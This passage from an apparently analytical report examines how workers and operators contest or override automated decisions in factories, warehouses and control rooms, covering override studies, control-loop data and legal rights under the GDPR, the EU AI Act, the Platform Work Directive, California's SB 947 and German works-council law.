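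Figliè and colleagues recommend combining a chat assistant with a display that people can inspect. This also seems sensible for contesting decisions, since a planner who doubts an answer needs to see the figures behind it. However, their experiment measured whether people intended to rely on the system again, not whether they rejected its bad advice, so it cannot show which interface makes mistakes easier to catch.

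The 2026 experiment closest to a production line is much smaller. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) studied three experienced press-line operators at a car-industry manufacturer that used lean production, which aims to remove waste from every step. The operators dealt with four faults at a simulated control panel that used data from a hydraulic press. They were tested with a display that gave only warnings and error codes, and with one that added causes, indications of confidence and recommended actions.

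Apak recorded response time, accuracy and trust, and measured workload with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. According to the paper, operators spent more effort interpreting the bare warnings and their trust varied more, while the fuller display produced more balanced trust. The paper gives no numerical results for any of the four measures, so readers cannot judge how large the differences were. The operators also saw the same faults under both conditions and might have remembered them. Even a clear improvement could have come from the recommended actions, which operators can follow without understanding the cause of a fault.

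According to the paper's abstract, more automation reduces workload but weakens the response to unusual situations, although the experiment compared two displays, not levels of automation. A table that seems to favour explainable systems is a conceptual comparison with an "ideal scenario", not a set of measurements. Apak calls the work exploratory and acknowledges that the differences lack statistical validation, so it is best read as a plan for a larger experiment.

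Unusual situations are still a serious concern in control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes operators who monitor an automated plant for long periods with little to do, then suddenly have a critical role when the automation fails and an alarm sounds. It recommends studying the records that plants already keep of how operators interact with their systems, which few researchers have used to predict errors. These records could show whether an operator who has accepted hundreds of correct forecasts still checks the next one, which a half-hour experiment could not.

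### Overrides in warehouses and shops

Companies have tested overrides over longer periods in logistics and retail. Packers in Alibaba Group warehouses receive instructions from software on which items to put in which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to a summary of the paper from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, they typically chose a larger box, which took longer and used more material.

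The researchers distinguish two causes, both of which are included in the override rate. In an "information deviation", the packer has information that the software lacks and has a better solution. She might see, for example, that a padded coat won't fold to the size listed in the database. In a "complexity deviation", she is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly, perhaps because it requires fitting many items together like a puzzle.

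Sun and colleagues adapted the software to packers' behaviour instead of trying to make packers obey it. They trained a model on past overrides to predict which packages packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the software's instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this reduced switches to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. Packers had thus changed the system without filling in a complaint form. But the model predicted what packers would probably do, not whether they were right, so the software could also adapt to a bad habit.

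*Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a second-hand account in the newsletter Shopifreaks, describes a similar conflict. Managers reportedly bypassed a staffing program that they said overreacted to brief slowdowns, and Amazon reportedly planned to enforce its use more strictly. If the managers were right, stricter enforcement would improve the compliance figures but make staffing worse.

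Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured how overriding an automated tool affected profit at an American retailer of car parts. The tool flagged underperforming products for removal from stores, and the retailer's buyers overrode it to keep more than half of them. The company then followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random (George Mason University, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, 2021). The trial covered more than 30,000 products over 12 months.

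The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The tool had little sales history for new parts, while buyers could learn about early demand from suppliers, who also sold to car dealers. The overall result was negative because most products were mature or declining, and the tool did better on those. A company that looked only at the average would have abolished the overrides and lost the benefit of the buyers' knowledge about new products.

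Later research also suggests that being able to override software does not ensure that people do it well. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, an undated research summary, reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when past data were limited or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when they faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that store managers kept delaying orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

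A factory could use this approach by giving people more freedom to override a model where it has little relevant data, such as on a new board layout, and asking for stronger evidence where it has a long record. It could also test a random sample of the boards on which people overrode the model to see whether the overrides were right. It should not copy the retailer's trial for decisions about people. Ignoring a random half of buyers' objections costs some profit, but doing the same with valid objections to workers' scores would leave those workers with scores the factory knew to be wrong.

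### Control loops in manual mode

Process plants have the longest record of people switching automation off. Most of their automatic controls are PID controllers, which compare a measurement such as temperature with its target and adjust a valve based on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. An operator can put such a controller in manual mode and set the valve herself, and the override may last for years.

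Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, analysed Honeywell data on 26,000 controllers around 2000. They classified 36% as "open loop", meaning they were in manual mode or stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the sampled data. Elsewhere they put the share at almost 30% and say that operators had removed the automatic control. The figures differ slightly, and the larger one includes controllers that no operator had touched.

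*Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) gives a more recent and lower estimate. In its data from 116 plants, 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5% were occasionally outside it. Nash compares this with a 1993 claim that operators ran more than 30% of controllers manually. Better equipment could well have reduced manual operation, but the older figure was anecdotal and the definitions differ. Nash also runs the company that sells the monitoring software used to collect the new data, so these plants had all bought a product for finding such problems. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) still repeated a figure of 30%, taken from a 2015 source.

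None of these figures measures distrust. Some controllers, such as those used only at startup, are meant to be off most of the time. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes operators who use manual mode to handle large disturbances, change a target or calm an unstable response. According to Nash, operators also tend to take over critical or dangerous loops near a limit, and commonly say they feel safer in control.

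Operators may also be right that the automation is making things worse. The 2016 paper reports that 30% of control loops in a typical plant increase the variation they should reduce, and only 25% improve the process. Switching off a harmful controller is a good override, although leaving it off for years means nobody has fixed the cause.

Desborough and Miller describe a scenario in which a night operator changes a controller's tuning to maximize production. The day operator, who doesn't know about the change, is trying to save energy and receives repeated alarms. He switches the controller to manual, which stops the alarms but wastes some energy, and spends the rest of his shift adjusting the valve by hand. No one learns from his override what caused the alarms. A record of the tuning change and a message to the control engineer could have led to a lasting correction.

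Some overrides never appear in the records. Model predictive control, which forecasts how a process will respond and chooses settings to match, resembles the software in a cyber-physical system more closely than a PID controller does. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of these controllers were inoperative. Operators had made a similar number almost useless by tightening the limits until the software could adjust almost nothing. A plant that recorded only whether the software was on would count those operators as accepting it.

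### The right to contest and perceived fairness

Packers, buyers and control-room operators overrule software that gives them instructions or runs their equipment, but the closest experiments on people contesting decisions about themselves come from outside industry. Those experiments measure whether people find a process fair rather than whether it corrects mistakes.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people an online description of a fictional loan process. The description varied in whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether applicants could contest the decision. Some participants read about a loan for a holiday and others about a loan for a home. The researchers measured informational fairness (what people are told) separately from procedural fairness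 (how the decision is made).

Explanations raised perceived informational fairness, and the right to contest raised perceived procedural fairness. Both perceptions were associated with higher ratings of overall fairness. There was no evidence that human oversight affected either perception, or that the size of the stakes mattered. This supports treating explanation and review as separate requirements in a factory.

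Even with an appeal process, participants could still give low ratings to how much voice and influence over the outcome people had. Human oversight may even have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer. The effect of a right to contest seems to depend on how the organisation offers it.

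In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found more support for human involvement. They interviewed 21 people who rented out holiday properties, then surveyed 223 people about a city's plan to detect illegal rentals. Participants thought a human working with an AI system was more capable and better-intentioned than the system alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also thought the combination had more integrity. People who rated ability and integrity highly tended to consider the process fairer. In the 2023 scenario, the human had checked only cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and participants may have seen little value in such a limited role.

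In both experiments, people judged a process they had only read about, without lodging an appeal, waiting for an answer or being refused. The assembler might consider a procedure fair on paper but be afraid to use it, because he has to keep working for the people he challenges. A factory could also raise its fairness ratings by announcing an appeal route that never changes a score. To detect this, it would have to re-examine a sample of disputed scores and compare the share that were wrong with the share that reviewers corrected.

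## Legal rights and workplace disputes

An assembler whose employer refuses to re-examine his score may have a legal right to a review. An inspector who disputes a camera's result for a board has fewer such rights, because lawmakers have mostly protected people against decisions about people. Product-safety law covers decisions about machines, and it places duties on manufacturers and relies on public authorities to check that they comply.

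### Human intervention and contesting under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A dismissal clearly has such effects, and a lost bonus probably would. Van Kolfschooten (2024) examines the article in *A health-conformant reading*.

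An employer may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the worker explicitly consents, or if a specific law allows it. In the first two cases, the worker can demand human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. If a supervisor opens the assembler's record, sees the low score and confirms it, a human has intervened. But the assembler has contested the score only if someone with the power to change the result considers his reason for disputing it, such as the false calls.

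The employer must report what it has done about a request within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. But the GDPR doesn't list grounds on which a challenge must succeed or require a reviewer independent of the original decision. According to van Kolfschooten, legal scholars have severely criticised Article 22 for its lack of practical effect.

Much of the argument over Article 22 is about the word "solely". If any human involvement exempted a decision, an employer could avoid the article by having a supervisor click "approve". Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities rule this out by requiring the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

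An employer's word that a person reviewed an automated decision is not enough. The best-known ruling on token review concerns the platform Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the city's Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to information about the automated decisions.

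In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice widened the article's scope in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, the assembler's score could be the decision if his supervisor nearly always follows it. The employer might reply that the supervisor knows the assembler, while a lender often sees only a score. Records of how often supervisors depart from the score would help to settle this, but supervisors who check an accurate score properly might also follow it nearly every time.

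### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Ploug and Holm found this phrase vague in 2020, and the Court of Justice made it more precise in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's software rated the customer's credit as poor.

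The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

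Like Ploug and Holm, the Court treats explanation mainly as a way for people to express their view and contest the decision. But it also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The assembler could not learn from such a counterfactual explanation which of his rejects were false calls; he would need the records behind the count. He can ask for a copy of his personal data under Article 15, whether or not a supervisor took part in the decision.

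Article 16 may be more useful to him than Article 22. It lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, again regardless of how much of the decision was automatic. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a count that includes sound boards is inaccurate as a measure of defective work, even if the employer argues that the camera did reject those boards. Correction would not help him if he accepts the count but objects to its use for pay. If the employer relies on its "legitimate interests" to process the data, he can object under Article 21, and the employer must then show compelling grounds for continuing.

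### Worker management under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists systems for promoting or dismissing workers, for monitoring and evaluating their performance, and for allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits. Three articles matter most for contesting their output:

- Under Article 14, suppliers must design the system so that a human overseer can interpret an output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
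- Under Article 26, an employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system.
- Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

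Article 86 of the AI Act gives workers a right to an explanation of a decision but not to a review of it. Van Kolfschooten points out that it also doesn't cover decisions made with AI medical devices. Factory workers rated by an AI system will therefore have a right to an explanation under the Act that most of the patients Ploug and Holm had in mind will lack.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, has delayed these rights. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027. Unless a court reads the Act differently,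 workers can hardly rely on Article 86 before then.

Some workers may wait much longer, because the Act will cover private companies' older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the new date. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that accompany the law, a system counts as older if the first unit of the same type and model reached the market before that date. If a factory buys a rating program in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, its workers might therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act. Suppliers and workers may also disagree about whether routinely retraining a system is a significant design change.

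A program that only adds up the assembler's rejects may be too simple to count as AI, and the supplier sold the camera for quality control. When the factory feeds the camera's results into a worker's score, it gives the camera a new purpose, and Article 25 can then make the factory the "provider", with the duties of a supplier. Under the Omnibus text, the original supplier must help a new provider with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to change the system into a high-risk one. A camera supplier could therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in the manual, leaving the factory without the information a reviewer would need.

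### Stronger rights for platform workers

Couriers and drivers who get their work through apps will soon have more specific rights than factory assemblers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers employed and self-employed people whose work is organised by a digital labour platform, so it does not cover a factory's ordinary staff.

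Under the directive, only a human may decide to close a platform worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. They must receive written reasons if the platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them. They can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise, substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

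The platform also may not dismiss or discipline the overseers for doing their job. A similar rule would benefit an inspector who worries about blame each time she overrules the camera.

The directive also covers decisions that software supported but did not make. If the same rule applied in a factory, the assembler could ask for a review without first proving how much his supervisor relied on the score.

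### California's law on automated discipline

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use any output the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

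The employee must also receive a separate written notice naming a contact, and can request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. Retaliation is illegal. In an enforcement case, once someone shows that the decision involved an automated system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

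This is closer to a check before the decision than to a right to contest it. The employee learns of the decision after the human has approved it, and the statute gives no right to a second review. The reviewer may also use the same data that produced the output. In the assembler's case, the reviewer could add up the camera's rejects again and confirm the total. A careful reviewer would ask whether the boards were defective and might find the count misleading, but the law doesn't specify how thorough the check must be.

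The law's scope is also uncertain. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies". Courts will probably have to define it. According to the same article, productivity scores and performance trackers could fall under the law. A bare count of rejects might not be covered, since the statute excludes calculators and databases. If a low score costs the assembler a bonus, he would first have to show that losing it was discipline.

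An earlier bill went further than SB 947, covering almost all employment decisions, including evaluations and job assignments, and usually requiring notice before an employer used the software (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). SB 947 applies at the end of the process, so a worker may be rated for months before the rating leads to a decision that the law covers.

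The table compares the rights of people about whom software helps to decide:

| Law | Who can use it | What they can demand | Time limit | Ground for changing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a significant, solely automated decision | Human intervention, a hearing, a chance to contest | One month, or three if complex | Not specified |
| GDPR, Article 16 | Anyone whose personal data are wrong | Correction of the data | One month, or three if complex | Inaccurate data |
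| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | An explanation | None | None, since there is no review |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers | Reasons and a review | Two weeks | Infringement of their rights |
| SB 947 | Employees in California whom an employer disciplines or dismisses | Notice and a description of their data | Notice comes with the decision | The reviewer must reject a misleading output |

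Kaminski and Urban distinguish rules from standards and procedural from substantive rights, which gives four types of contestation procedure. Article 22 is closest to a procedural standard, because it lets people contest a decision but leaves most of the details open. The directive's two-week deadline for replying is a procedural rule. SB 947 contains a substantive standard, because somebody has to judge what is "misleading". A ban on counting boards that the inspector has released would be a substantive rule. None of these laws contains one, but a works agreement or company policy could.

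### Decisions about machines

When the inspector disputes the camera's result for a board, the decision is not about a person, so none of the rights in the table applies. The main law for machinery is the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

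The regulation has special requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", such as software that keeps learning in use. These systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and space. Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

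These duties resemble the records and overrides that a contestable factory needs, but they serve a narrower purpose. The decision records exist only to show a national authority that the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons for requesting them. An operator has no right to see them. The ability to correct the machine also concerns safety, so it doesn't entitle her to change a conveyor speed that ruins chocolate but endangers nobody. An ergonomic requirement comes closer to providing an explanation, because it says that such a machine must, where relevant, tell operators in a way they can understand what it is going to do and why.

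Before the Omnibus, a learning safety component in a machine could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Omnibus moves machinery into the part of the AI Act's Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. In exchange, the European Commission must add requirements on high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but warns that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

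The Omnibus text lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect. The list includes the design rules in Article 14, so machines should still come with ways to oversee and stop them. It omits Article 26, which requires employers to give overseers training and authority. A manager could therefore discourage an operator from using a stop button that the manufacturer had to provide. A 1989 EU workplace-safety directive gives the operator some protection, because it bars employers from penalising workers who leave their post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger.

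There is also a gap of about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, during which the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards exist, manufacturers have to assess risks against current technical standards and should take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

These rules do not cover most production software. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for quality control, performance optimisation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules would not normally cover the camera on the circuit-board line or a scheduler. However, if the factory uses a machine's data to rate its operator, the AI Act's rules on worker management can still apply to the rating, even if the machine is moved to another part of the Act.

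### Works councils and unions

German law gives workers influence over such systems whether the software judges a person or a part. In companies with an elected works council, the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technical equipment designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to cover any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A factory could therefore need the council's agreement for an inspection camera bought to find bad solder, if the camera's records can be traced to an assembler.

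If the two sides disagree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The employer must also inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. When the council has to assess AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the council doesn't have to prove it needs one. This addresses the problem that nobody can challenge a purchase until the contract is signed.

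The same Act also contains older individual rights that suit the assembler well. He can ask the employer to explain how it calculated his pay and discuss its assessment of his performance. If he feels unfairly treated, he can lodge a complaint and bring in a member of the works council. The employer must tell him its decision and may not disadvantage him for complaining. If the employer rejects the complaint, the council can take it up and in some cases refer it to the conciliation committee. He can use these rights without showing that the software is AI or that the decision was fully automated.

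A system can be unlawful even if a collective agreement allows it. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled on an insurance company's plan to record its claims handlers' individual work steps throughout their working time and compare the totals. A conciliation committee had approved rules for the system, but the court struck them down as too serious an intrusion on the handlers' personal rights. Although the case concerned office work, its reasoning would still be relevant to a line that times each assembly step in tenths of a second, like the one where Schaupp worked.

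Works councils also have limits. Many workplaces don't have one, and a council that negotiates for everyone may give up a point that matters greatly to one worker. Collective bargaining carries a similar risk in California, where SB 947 does not apply to workers whose collective agreement explicitly waives it, though the agreement must itself protect them from algorithmic management.

Unions want earlier and broader involvement than most countries' laws require. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, adopted a position paper in May 2024 that demands a "human-in-command" principle for all digital technology at work. It wants workers' representatives to be able to assess a system before its introduction, with comprehensive information, enough time and outside experts of their choice. It also warns that companies may use "human-centric" programmes as window dressing. Meeting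 these demands would help assemblers prevent a bad scoring rule, but it would not give a worker a way to contest a mistake in his own score.

A union can also go to court over a scoring rule that no single worker could easily challenge. Deliveroo's platform in Italy ranked couriers partly by whether they cancelled booked shifts late, and those with better rankings could book shifts first. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled for three unions and awarded them €50,000. It found the ranking discriminatory because it treated a courier who was on strike like one who simply didn't turn up. The finding didn't depend on any error in the figures. The assembler would need this kind of argument if his count were accurate but reflected badly made connectors.

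### Amazon's warehouses

The most thoroughly documented dispute about rating manual workers began in France in 2019. Press reports and employee complaints led the data protection regulator, CNIL, to investigate Amazon's French warehouses, according to the law firm Willkie. Workers there record their tasks with handheld scanners, and Amazon used the scans to measure speed, errors and inactivity. In January 2024 CNIL announced a €32 million fine. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that CNIL called the system "excessively intrusive", considered some of the measurements illegal, and objected to keeping all the data on every worker for 31 days.

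Amazon appealed that March, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024). The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, gave its decision on 23 December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* describes three measurements that the court allowed:

| Indicator | What it recorded | Why the court accepted it |
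|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing items | It detected possible storage errors and did not set a working speed |
| Idle time | A scanner inactive for more than ten minutes | It ignored shorter pauses |
| Latency time | Scanner activity just before and after breaks | It covered only a limited period |

The court upheld the finding on storage. Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for the full 31 days, and the court considered this serious negligence. It reduced the fine to €15 million. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, lists the same amount in its entry *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE*.

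Workers' complaints helped start a case that limited the data Amazon could keep about all of them, which no individual correction would have done. But the ruling came six years after the first inspections, and the case addressed whether the monitoring was lawful, not whether any particular worker's score was right.

The ruling on storage also makes scores harder to contest, because a worker who disputes a score after two months needs the data behind it. Under the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can demand that the company keep them, even when the company no longer needs them, but must ask before the company deletes them. A factory could keep the evidence behind decisions that affect pay until the time for a challenge has passed, allow only reviewers to access it, and delete the rest of the data early.

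California addresses warehouse monitoring by giving workers access to the data. A law in force since 2022 requires large warehouse employers to describe each quota to the workers it applies to. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 947, a quota may not prevent workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules, and employers may not punish a worker for missing a quota that does. A worker who believes a quota has broken these rules can request the last 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

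In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations of the state's quota law at two warehouses, mainly for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, saying it had no fixed quotas. It compared workers with their peers, which the Commissioner considered exactly the kind of system the law was meant to cover. A factory that scored assemblers against the average could make the same argument as Amazon, but the law covers only warehouses.

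### Decisions that no individual right reaches

Some of the automated decisions that affect workers most are not clearly covered by either the rules for people or the rules for machines. For example, a predictive-maintenance program may schedule a repair for Saturday, so a technician has to work that weekend. A scheduler may move a job to another line because boards were rejected, so two workers have to move with it. The AI Act's rule on task allocation covers decisions based on behaviour or personal traits, so it probably does not cover one based on a bearing's vibration or a shortage of parts. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply only if nobody meaningfully approved the change and its effect on the worker was significant enough.

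The operator who objects to a belt speed and the inspector who wants the camera's cut-off changed also have no individual right to a review. A supplier whose connectors the camera wrongly rejects has no such right either, unless its contract with the factory provides one.

The case for a right to contest automated decisions about machines is strongest where those decisions change someone's hours, pay or workload. A technician who has to work the weekend because software predicts that a bearing will fail loses as much time as if the software had been assessing her. She may also know that the bearing is new and the sensor is loose, which makes her objection useful to the factory. An inspector who overrides the same false defect alert fifty times a day can do nothing about its cause unless someone is required to answer her.

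An obvious objection to formal review is the number of decisions it would have to cover. In the earlier example, the camera rejected 293 boards from one batch, and a formal review with written reasons for each would cost far more than most of the boards. Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools applies more strongly here than to dismissals. Employers could also argue that operators already have a better remedy, because they can examine a board or restore a speed themselves, and that formal procedures would slow them down. Some decisions also need to stay in force during a review. For instance, a right to contest an emergency shutdown could not include a right to restart the machine before the review is finished.

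These objections are strong against a right to contest every machine decision, but weak against a right that depends on the decision's consequences. The technician could have a right to a prompt review of any order that changes her shift, whatever data produced it. The number of reviews would be manageable because a plant reschedules people far less often than it inspects boards. For board rejections, requiring the employer to investigate repeated reports of the same fault and reply to the people who made them would probably achieve more than an individual right to appeal each one. The AI Act allows both measures, because it lets member states and collective agreements give workers more protection than it does.
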